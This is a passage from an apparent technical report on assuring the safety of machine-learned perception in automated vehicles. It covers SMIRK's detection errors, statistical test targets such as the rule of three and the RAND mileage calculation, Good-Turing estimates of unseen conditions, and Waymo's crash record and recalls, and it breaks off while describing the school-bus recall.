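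Detailed evidence on the causes of misperception comes from SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by its developers Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, reports the system's errors as well as its successes.

One cause of misperception is a condition that is rare or absent in training. The training images for SMIRK's pedestrian detector showed three adults, while the final test images showed three other figures: a woman in business clothes, a male road worker and a child. The detector missed the pedestrian in 4,255 test images, 4,126 of which showed the child. In nearly all of those 4,126 images, the child was more than 80 m away, beyond the range SMIRK has to cover.

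Borg and colleagues attribute these misses to the small number of pixels that a distant child occupies, which would make the input itself ambiguous. The test cannot separate this cause from a gap in the training data, because the child was both smaller than the adults and new to the detector. More training pictures of children would help with such a gap, but a lack of pixels calls for a better camera.

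Ambiguity is easier to see at the edge of an image, where a pedestrian may be only partly visible. In an earlier test with 139,526 images, the pedestrian was entering or leaving the camera's view in only 778, but those images accounted for 169 of the detector's 191 misses. Training can teach a model to recognise partly visible people more often, but it cannot recover what the camera did not record.

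A model can also learn a cue that holds only in its training data. SMIRK's simulated world contains only what its developers put there, so at first almost anything that stood out from the road and the grass was a pedestrian. The developers had to add images of cylinders before the model could distinguish people from simple shapes. Even then, it often mistook cones, spheres and pyramids for pedestrians. A real road contains far more objects, but a collection of real images can also have accidental regularities.

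A detector's confidence may not match its accuracy. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90% of the detections it makes with 0.9 confidence are correct. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) cites earlier research showing that calibration gets worse when the data differ from the training data. Henriksson and colleagues trained four image classifiers, one of which was generally more confident about random noise than about photographs of the kind it had learned from. Low confidence is therefore an unreliable warning when the input is unfamiliar, which is when a warning would be most useful.

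### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 5% of them, with each miss independent. The chance that it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames of a given second is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

Now suppose that fog occurs in 1 encounter in 1,000, and that in half of those encounters it blinds the detector from start to finish. The detector then fails completely in 1 encounter in 2,000, about five billion times as often as in the first calculation. Yet if all encounters last equally long, the fog raises the average miss rate only from 5% to about 5.05%, which few tests of average accuracy would detect.

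The fog numbers are hypothetical, but misses do cluster. In the final test of SMIRK, the detector missed about 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, roughly 70 times as high.

Clustering causes problems for developers who set a limit on the miss rate per image. Pai describes an aircraft that uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while taxiing. The system confirms a sign if the detector reports it in at least 6 of 12 images, and the safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. Pai treats the images as independent and requires the detector to miss the sign in no more than 10% of them. At that rate, the binomial formula gives about 1 missed sign in 20,000, well within the limit.

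At the opposite extreme, the detector misses all 12 images of some signs and none of the others. If it still misses 10% of images, it misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the allowed rate. Pai acknowledges that successive video images are correlated and argues that independence is acceptable for setting the requirement, as long as nobody assumes it when verifying the system. The verification then has to count whole encounters with signs, because a detector can meet the 10% limit and still miss far too many signs.

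Developers can guard against a misleading average by specifying the conditions in the performance requirement. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose this for cameras in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They list 22 things that can degrade an image, such as a scratched lens or low light, in five groups. Removing impossible combinations within each group leaves 252 sets of conditions in which a detector might have to meet its target.

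This proposal has no test results, and it leaves out some plausible cases. For example, it never combines a scratched lens with low light, because the two are in different groups. Combining all five groups would produce about 80 million sets.

### A performance target in rain and at a distance

In an October 2026 study, Patel and Jung tested whether a detector that meets a performance target in one condition also meets it in another. The detector finds cars in lidar data and discards uncertain detections. This reduces the risk of braking for a car that does not exist, but when the detector discards a correct detection, the planning software receives no information from it about a real car.

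The detector consists of four networks with the same design and different random starting points. It reports a car only if at least three of them do. One measure of uncertainty rises as the networks' estimates of the car's position and size diverge, and the other rises as their average confidence falls. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

The target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and then averaged over frames. Patel and Jung set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, and also tried 5% and 10% for exploration only. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and a marked car's box is at least half of the volume the two boxes cover together.

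They used two public collections of recorded driving, KITTI and nuScenes:

| | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 3,769 | 6,019 |
| Separate recordings | 45 | 150 |
| Car detections | 27,175 | 40,036 |
| Share of marked cars found before any rejection | 86% | 40% |
| Boundary between near and far | 34.8 m | 21.4 m |

The test has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold using data from one condition, such as near distance. A statistical method called Learn then Test ensures with 95% probability that the threshold meets the limit, provided that later data come from the same distribution.
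2. Apply the same threshold to data from another condition, such as far distance, and calculate a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there.
3. If the whole interval is within the limit, the target is "applicable" in the new condition. If the whole interval is above the limit, the target is "not applicable". Otherwise the data do not settle the question.

Besides comparing distances, Patel and Jung used nuScenes to compare clear weather with rain. As a control, they moved thresholds between the two datasets, each with its own detector. They repeated everything with five random splits of the data.

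With every frame counted as independent evidence, 168 of 240 outcomes were decisive. At the 1% limit, the target failed in all five divisions only when a threshold for disagreement about position was moved from nuScenes to KITTI. It also failed in some divisions after two of the changes in distance, but never after a change in weather. At the looser 10% limit, thresholds from near distance often failed at far distance, and thresholds from clear weather often failed in rain, but thresholds moved in the opposite directions held. Even with every frame counted, there was too little data for any threshold to meet the 0.1% or 0.01% limit.

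The reasons for failure varied. The table shows four changes that led to failures, each for one measure of uncertainty. The ranking score, AUROC, measures how well uncertainty separates wrong detections from correct ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Change of condition | Share of all detections that were wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% to 76% | 0.915 to 0.845 |
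| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% to 51% | 0.729 to 0.655 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 33% to 42% | 0.844 to 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% to 55% | 0.749 to 0.905 |

In rain, the ranking score was slightly better than in clear weather. But with a threshold chosen for the 10% limit, the system accepted 17% of wrong detections on average, up from 9%. Uncertainty still ranked the detections well, but there were more wrong ones, and they were distributed differently across the frames. Detections on KITTI had lower uncertainty overall than those on nuScenes, so a threshold chosen on nuScenes accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. A developer who looked only at the ranking score would not have expected either increase.

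Meeting the target at the 1% limit meant losing most of the correct detections. The thresholds that still worked after a change of condition kept at most 29% of them. Thresholds chosen in the same condition kept a median of at most 33%, so most of the loss came from the strict limit and not from the change. A frame in which the system accepts nothing counts as having no errors, so a threshold can pass by rejecting almost everything. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed cars.

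The frame counts also overstate the evidence. Annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same place. If each recording counts as one independent unit, the smallest number needed to show that a limit α is met, with a probability of error δ, is

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 1%, this calculation requires 299 recordings to choose a threshold and, at the stricter δ of 2.5%, another 368 to test it. No wrong detection can be accepted in any of these recordings. Neither collection is large enough. Counted this way, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decisive, all favourable and all at the 10% limit.

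The evidence for failures in rain and at a distance is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. The rainy recordings also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. Patel and Jung trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time, which may have made the networks worse than a commercial detector. The amount of data a test needs, however, doesn't depend on the detector. Choosing and testing a threshold at the 1% limit in each of the 252 sets of camera conditions above would take at least 168,000 independent recordings.

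### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A developer can add a separate check, called out-of-distribution detection, that compares each input with the training data and rejects it if it looks too different. This should help most with conditions that are absent from training.

Checks meant to reject unfamiliar images also reject some familiar ones, because the two kinds overlap. Henriksson and colleagues compared three such checks on four classifiers. When they set a check to catch 95% of images from an unfamiliar collection of everyday photographs, it also rejected between 46% and 72% of familiar images. With pictures of house numbers, which look less like the training data, the false rejections ranged from 10% to 67%. These percentages come from tests on small pictures in 2022 and are weak evidence about a modern driving system, but any such check must balance missing unfamiliar images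 against rejecting familiar ones.

SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder should reconstruct images badly if they are unlike its training images, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the reconstruction error exceeds a fixed threshold. The developers first fed the autoencoder whole images, which worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a single odd object barely affected the error. They therefore gave it only the area around each detected pedestrian. They also switched it off for objects closer than 10 m, where it was unreliable, probably because the training set contained few close-up images.

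In the final test, the filter reduced false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23, as its designers intended, and removed every simple shape. But it also rejected real people, and the miss rate within 50 m rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, an increase of 2,762 misses.

Of the 2,762 additional misses caused by the filter, 2,546 were of the male road worker, 203 were of the child and 13 were of the woman. The filter probably rejected the road worker so often because the training images showed only people in casual or business clothes, which made work clothes unfamiliar. The detector itself had missed him in only 54 of more than 69,000 images, which shows that a model can still be right about an unfamiliar input.

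Two design choices further limit the filter. It examines only objects that the detector has already labelled as pedestrians, so it can prevent braking but cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed. Once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, so one mistaken rejection can last for the whole encounter, like the fog in the earlier calculation.

### Perception contracts

A car can allow for the likely error in doubtful outputs instead of discarding them. A perception contract gives a range of outputs for each true state of the vehicle, but a moving car has only the output, so it cannot use the contract directly. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore reverses the contract to give, for each output, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the most dangerous of those states.

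Suppose the detector reports a car 30 m ahead, but the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 m. The controller acts as if the car were 22 m away.

The paper proves that this keeps the vehicle safe, assuming that the controller is safe when perception is perfect, that the set always includes the true state, and that any action safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the less dangerous ones.

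The researchers tested the method in a simulator on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect information about its surroundings, the car completed all of them safely. With learned detectors for vehicles and lanes, it completed the 9 scenarios in clear weather and failed all 45 in bad weather, mainly fog and rain. The correction prevented 33 of the 45 failures and lengthened those journeys by an average of 2.8%.

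In the other 12 scenarios, the set did not always contain the true state. The researchers had estimated the sets from about 5,000 examples, and in separate test data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. This is another average that can hide clusters of errors. How much perception error a car can tolerate also depends partly on its controller. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, and none involved the one with the simplest steering rule.

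The assumption about safe actions is also harder to satisfy in traffic. If another vehicle is close behind, braking for the nearest possible position of the car ahead could cause a rear-end collision. Missed objects are a different problem. If the detector sometimes misses a car at 20 m in fog, there may be a car at 20 m even when the output is "no car ahead". A contract that covered this error regardless of the weather would make the vehicle slow down on every empty road.

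### The safety case for SMIRK

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Borg and colleagues wrote one for SMIRK's learned component using the AMLAS guidance, which calls for 34 items of evidence about requirements, data, training, testing and deployment.

The developers of SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians, made its task as easy as they could. It has to work only on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Radar first detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds. A detector then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, an autoencoder checks the result, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

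Training, internal testing and final verification each used a separate group of simulated figures, and a different company did the verification. In 25 complete driving scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. In 13 further scenarios with a simple shape, SMIRK did not brake.

SMIRK's developers published the whole case, so outsiders can check it, and one of the requirements does not match its test. The requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the verification used a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, a component meant to make SMIRK safer, the result was 2.3%, which is within the test's limit but above the requirement's. Without it, the result was 0.13%, so the autoencoder caused the failure to meet the requirement.

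SMIRK's developers adapted several limits, including 93% accuracy within 80 m, from examples in earlier work and checked that SMIRK worked with them. This is another weakness, because they did not derive the limits from an acceptable level of risk, as Pai does for the aircraft. A regulator could therefore confirm that SMIRK meets a limit without learning how many people it would hit. SMIRK was a demonstration never intended for a real car, but a real car's safety case could have the same weakness.

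### How much assurance can rest on learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that any amount of testing could close such gaps for a system that must almost never fail. If a system has run for *n* hours without a failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without one is only about even. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the level expected of critical aircraft systems, testing alone would take about 115,000 years. (Later sections deal with statistics from whole fleets.)

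Aircraft makers reach that level by combining tests with a close understanding of the design. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, including design mistakes, then *n* hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more without one. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this prediction is not justified for a learned model. Developers arrive at its behaviour by experimenting with a limited set of examples, and nobody understands how it works internally well enough to justify the initial confidence.

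One recommendation is to trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with guards, simpler systems that check their behaviour. In a self-driving car, a guard could calculate the stopping distance and brake if the car is going too fast for the nearest object. Engineers can verify that calculation thoroughly. But the guard needs the objects' positions, which usually come from learned perception. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the guard will treat the road as clear even though its calculation contains no error.

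The guard's assurance therefore depends on a model of the world that has much weaker assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers also have to improve the learned components. Where a guard needs learned perception, they suggest reducing the trust placed in that perception by using different kinds of perception, several layers of defence, and very narrow operating domains.

Their argument is strongest where safety depends on recognising what an object is. A guard can still be useful without recognising the object. SMIRK's radar detects that there is an object ahead, and Aslam and colleagues' hand-written backup groups lidar points without a trained model. However, such a guard is less able to predict what the object will do next. In Tempe, a rule that reacted only to objects in the car's lane would have had about 1.5 seconds to act, enough to reduce the impact speed but perhaps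 not to prevent the collision.

Combining different kinds of sensors also helps less when the same conditions make them fail. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each fail completely in 1 encounter in 2,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together in 1 encounter in 4 million. If the same fog caused all their failures, both would fail together in 1 encounter in 2,000, which is the same rate as for either detector alone.

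## Estimating the risk of scenarios nobody has listed

Developers can't design tests for area 3, the scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous, as they can for a known hazard such as fog. They can still estimate the total harm these scenarios cause by driving a representative mix of roads and counting what goes wrong. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) argues that some scenarios will always remain untested, so developers need a statistical estimate of the residual risk. Birkemeyer and colleagues counted 16 methods that ISO 21448 suggests for evaluating this risk.

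### From accident statistics to a test target

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk that developers will tolerate. In ISO's example, developers use traffic statistics to derive a reasonable level of one accident per X km. A validation target is a test result that would support the claim that the car meets the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours. ISO leaves the values of X and Y to the developers.

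Suppose a car's developers start from the US figure for 2013, which was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or one per 1.3 million miles. They want their car to cause at most half as many, or one per 2.6 million miles. If they estimate that one in 100 instances of hazardous behaviour injures someone, the car can behave hazardously at most once per 26,000 miles to meet that target. To support this with 95% confidence, they need about 78,000 miles of driving without hazardous behaviour, or 3,120 hours at 25 mph.

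Developers estimate that one in 100 instances of hazardous behaviour causes an injury, so counting hazardous behaviour instead of injuries makes the test 100 times shorter. But that estimate comes from scenarios they know. If hazardous behaviour in unlisted scenarios injures someone one time in ten, those scenarios could cause ten times as many injuries as the developers expect.

A criterion based on human crash rates also depends on where those rates were measured. Waymo compares its driverless taxis with human drivers in the same places, using benchmarks of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A criterion based on San Francisco would therefore allow more than three times as many crashes as one based on Phoenix. ISO notes that a validation target depends on the market where the car will be sold, and that one criterion may need several targets.

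### The rule of three

The figure of 78,000 miles comes from a short calculation known as the rule of three. Suppose an event has a chance *p* of happening in any one mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving *n* miles without the event is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

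After 78,000 clean miles, the bound is therefore one event in 26,000 miles. The true rate may be much lower.

The rule is useful for area 3 because it covers every cause of the event, including causes nobody has thought of. But it requires the test to contain the same mix of conditions that customers will meet.

### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The chance of getting through one mile without a death, *R*, was therefore 99.9999989%. For a confidence level *C* of 95%, the number of miles without a death that a driverless car needs to match this rate is

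n = ln(1 − C) / ln R ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. To show that they match the rate of reported injuries, the cars would need to drive only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would need to observe 96 deaths. That would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for a fleet that drives about 22 million miles a year.

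Safe cars can also fail the test, so failing is weak evidence that a car is worse than human drivers. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car that caused half as many deaths would pass 22% of the time, and one that caused 80% fewer would pass 55% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

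### Counting conditions seen only once

The rule of three uses only the fact that an event has not happened. Developers can learn more from the conditions their cars have already met. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of conditions that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next trip brings a new condition ≈ conditions seen once / number of trips

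If 40 conditions have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 trips, the chance that the next trip will involve a condition not seen before is about 40/10,000, or one in 250.

To see why this works, suppose a condition has a chance *p* of appearing on any trip. The chance that it is absent from the first *n* trips and appears on the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears on exactly one of the first *n* trips is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost exactly *n* times as large. This ratio holds for common and rare conditions alike, so developers can add up the chances for all conditions without knowing how many exist or how often each occurs.

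If another 15 conditions appeared exactly twice, the 0.4% estimate would have a rough 95% range of 0.24% to 0.56%. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) gives the estimator's largest average squared error for a given sample size and number of possible categories, but nobody knows how many categories of conditions can occur on a road.

A new condition may also be harmless. Suppose the car behaved hazardously in 2 of the 40 conditions seen once. The estimated chance of a new hazardous condition is then 2 in 10,000 per trip, although a count of two is too small for a precise estimate. If the car never behaved hazardously, the Good-Turing estimate would be zero, but the rule of three would give a more cautious upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

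Dividing conditions into finer categories raises the estimate because more conditions then appear only once, so developers should settle on the categories before they start counting. A person or software must also notice that a condition is new. A car that mistakes a pedestrian in a reflective costume for an ordinary object may record nothing unusual.

A machine-learned model may not handle a condition reliably after encountering it only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good-Turing approach to conditions that have appeared fewer than a chosen number of times. Developers can use the result to decide how much data each condition needs and when the system should abstain from predicting.

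### Heavy tails

Rare scenarios form a heavy tail when each is negligible on its own but together they are not. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) showed how a heavy tail could make a strategy of driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on fail. He compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and its developers test it for a billion miles.

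| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds found in testing | All, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those found | With luck, none remain | 1.01 million miles |

The developers can tell which world they are in from the Good-Turing estimate, but not from the total number of surprises, which is about 1,000 in both. If there are few kinds of surprise, almost none appear exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero. If there are many kinds, about 990 appear exactly once. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure.

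Koopman reaches his pessimistic result by assuming that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If the 100,000 kinds instead fell into 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member fixed the whole family, testing would reveal about 63% of the families and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman recommends looking for such families and adds that cars need a way to detect when they have encountered a surprise.

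It is not clear how heavy the tail is on real roads. Koopman's 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark in its title. He is more confident in his 2026 essay, where he thinks reducing the risk from novel cases to an acceptable level will take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. Fleet operators could test this by publishing how the number of conditions seen only once changes as their cars drive further.

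### Trips, software and roads

These calculations all assume that trips are independent, but many cars can meet the same unusual event. Suppose 30 cars from one fleet encounter streets closed for a marathon. The marathon no longer counts as a condition seen once, even though it happened only once, so the Good-Turing estimate will be too low. Developers can reduce this problem by counting days instead of trips, but they will have far fewer observations.

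The software also has to stay the same, because strictly speaking the count of miles starts again after every update. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week needs 55 weeks to cover 275 million miles, and its developers are unlikely to leave the software unchanged for that long.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites several papers on how much of the earlier evidence developers can keep after a software update. If engineers are 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the update did not make the car less safe, they can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets it. Two more updates with the same uncertainty would lower that minimum to 75%, then 65%. The engineers also need a good reason to be 90% sure about each update, particularly after retraining.

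Roads change too, and Koopman adds that cars encounter more unusual cases when operators expand to more cities. Evidence from Phoenix, for example, contains almost nothing about driving in snow.

### When to stop testing

Developers who fix the car after each failure and restart the test give it another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a car's death rate is exactly at the RAND limit and none of the fixes helps. It has a 5% chance of passing any one test of 275 million miles, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

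ISO's bibliography includes a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright on conservative stopping rules, which guard against stopping a test too early. One simple rule counts every mile and every failure, including failures the developers have since fixed. The required distance then rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to 435 million with one and 578 million with two.

Even this rule is slightly too lenient if developers extend the test whenever someone dies. For a car whose death rate is exactly at the limit, a single extension from 275 million to 435 million miles raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Developers should therefore plan any extensions in advance and make each stage longer.

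Road testing can be shorter when there is other evidence that the car is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a method called Conservative Bayesian Inference to the RAND problem. Engineers state how confident they were in the car before road testing, and the calculation makes the least favourable assumption consistent with what they stated.

Suppose they were initially 90% sure that the car's death rate was no more than a tenth of the RAND limit. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the rate is only just above the limit, because driving the car is then least likely to reveal the problem. They would then need about 76 million clean miles to be 95% sure that the car meets the limit. If they were initially only 50% sure, they would need about 300 million, which is more than the RAND figure.

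The method therefore helps only engineers who already have strong evidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone has for a learned model.

### Data from customers' cars

Test fleets are small, but manufacturers have millions of cars on the road. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' cars can supply representative data. Storage, bandwidth and privacy limit how much the cars can send, so the researchers reduce each drive to a series of actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down, and describe each movement with a mathematical curve.

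Developers could use such records to estimate how often a known scenario occurs. In 2024, the researchers had not settled how to represent how the scenario's features, such as speed and distance, vary together.

The records are less useful for discovering area 3 scenarios because they omit anything the format has no term for. They could show that a car cut in and braked, but not that a pedestrian wore a reflective costume. Unexpected driver takeovers and emergency reactions by the system are better clues because they can reveal a problem before anyone has identified its cause.

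### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has far more driverless miles than RAND's imaginary test fleet would cover in a decade. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
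|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in roughly 180 injury crashes, regardless of fault, whereas human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

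For this comparison, Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compared an earlier 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same places and on the same types of road.

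TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk or distracted, and Waymo could not adjust for the time of day. Both sets of figures also leave out vehicles that contributed to a crash without making contact. These problems could change the exact percentage but are unlikely to explain a reduction as large as 82%.

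### What a good average shows about area 3

Waymo's record is also evidence about area 3, because a crash counts whether or not anyone had listed its scenario. Listed and unlisted scenarios together led to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so the unlisted ones cannot have led to more than that. On these streets, the risk from unlisted scenarios has not been large enough to cancel out the cars' advantage over human drivers.

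A low average crash rate can hide a scenario that the cars handle badly. Suppose one scenario accounts for 0.1% of human drivers' injury crashes, or about one crash over the distance Waymo has driven. If the cars were ten times worse than human drivers in that scenario, they would have about ten such crashes, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%.

The record also provides little evidence about very rare events. By the rule of three, an event that has not happened in 271.3 million miles could still happen as often as once in 90 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would have one about every 18 weeks. A problem as rare as Cruise estimated its San Francisco collision to be would probably have appeared already in a fleet with Waymo's mileage.

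Deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a difference. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not count as a RAND test because it combines many versions of the software and covers only surface streets.

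For events that affect a whole city, the number of events a fleet has been through matters more than the number of miles it has driven. Koopman points to power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes, which could leave many driverless taxis needing help from remote staff at the same time. A fleet could drive a billion miles without encountering a major earthquake. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways. Hazards can still come to light after hundreds of millions of miles, as Waymo's recalls show (see the next section).

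Most of this evidence did not exist when Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver. Waymo uses a safety case and a set of tests with their own acceptance criteria, rather than the crash comparison, to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. It later uses the crash record to check whether this process worked.

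## Countermeasures, and hazards found in operation

Developers discover some hazards only after release, when cars encounter them on public roads. They can then use the same countermeasures as before release, but the cars are already carrying passengers. Waymo's recalls are the most detailed public record of how developers handle such hazards in driverless cars.

### Kinds of countermeasure

Clause 8 of ISO 21448 describes four kinds of measure. The most direct is to improve the system, for example with a better sensor, more training data or a corrected rule. If an emergency brake mistakes road signs for vehicles, its developers could retrain the classifier, or allow hard braking only when the camera and the radar agree. Rejecting uncertain detections is another measure of this kind, although it made SMIRK miss more real people.

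Developers can also restrict the function, either by shrinking the operational design domain or by limiting what the car may do within it. This does not improve perception, but the car meets the triggering condition less often or does less damage when it does. A restriction is usually the fastest measure because it requires no retraining or redesign, but it works only if a person or a system can tell when it applies.

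Handing over authority means passing control to a person. The driver needs enough warning to understand the situation, since a sudden handover can itself be dangerous. In a driverless taxi, the nearest equivalent to a driver is a remote assistance centre. In the Cruise crash, the car had started moving before the centre's staff connected.

Measures against foreseeable misuse include clearer displays, cabin cameras and software that won't switch on outside the conditions it was designed for. They matter most in cars that people own and drive. None of Waymo's recalls described here concerns misuse, because the company operates the cars itself and its passengers don't drive.

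### Watching the cars after release

Clause 13 of the standard requires manufacturers to plan, before release, how they will monitor the function, and to keep monitoring it while people use it. They look for hazardous behaviour that their analysis missed and for changes in the surroundings, such as new traffic rules. If the risk no longer meets the acceptance criteria, they must act.

Waymo owns its cars, so it can collect data from them and update them without asking customers to visit a workshop. According to its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews events and can restrict driving or order new software, and its Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall. In five of the eight recalls below, every affected car already had the fix when Waymo filed its report.

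| Report filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Likely insufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup that was being towed at an angle | Performance |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Both kinds |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | Either kind or both |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Mainly specification |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | Specification |
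| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Both kinds |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Not yet clear |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Probably specification |

The reports do not use ISO's categories, so the last column is an interpretation. The number of vehicles rises mainly because the fleet grew, and it is a poor measure of how serious each problem was.

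The three oldest recalls involved minor collisions without injuries. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, but cars that run the same software can repeat a rare mistake within minutes.

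The utility pole collision is an example of a multiple-point insufficiency. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that were all necessary for it to happen: the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the road, the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole stood in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. Waymo changed both the software and the map, although correcting either might have prevented this collision.

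The collisions with chains and gates show that a hazard can stay on the road long after developers know about it. NHTSA cited seven, the earliest in December 2022, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo says it had found the problem and begun improving the software before NHTSA started asking questions in May 2024. The improved version did not reach the whole fleet until 26 December 2024.

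### School buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must generally wait, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

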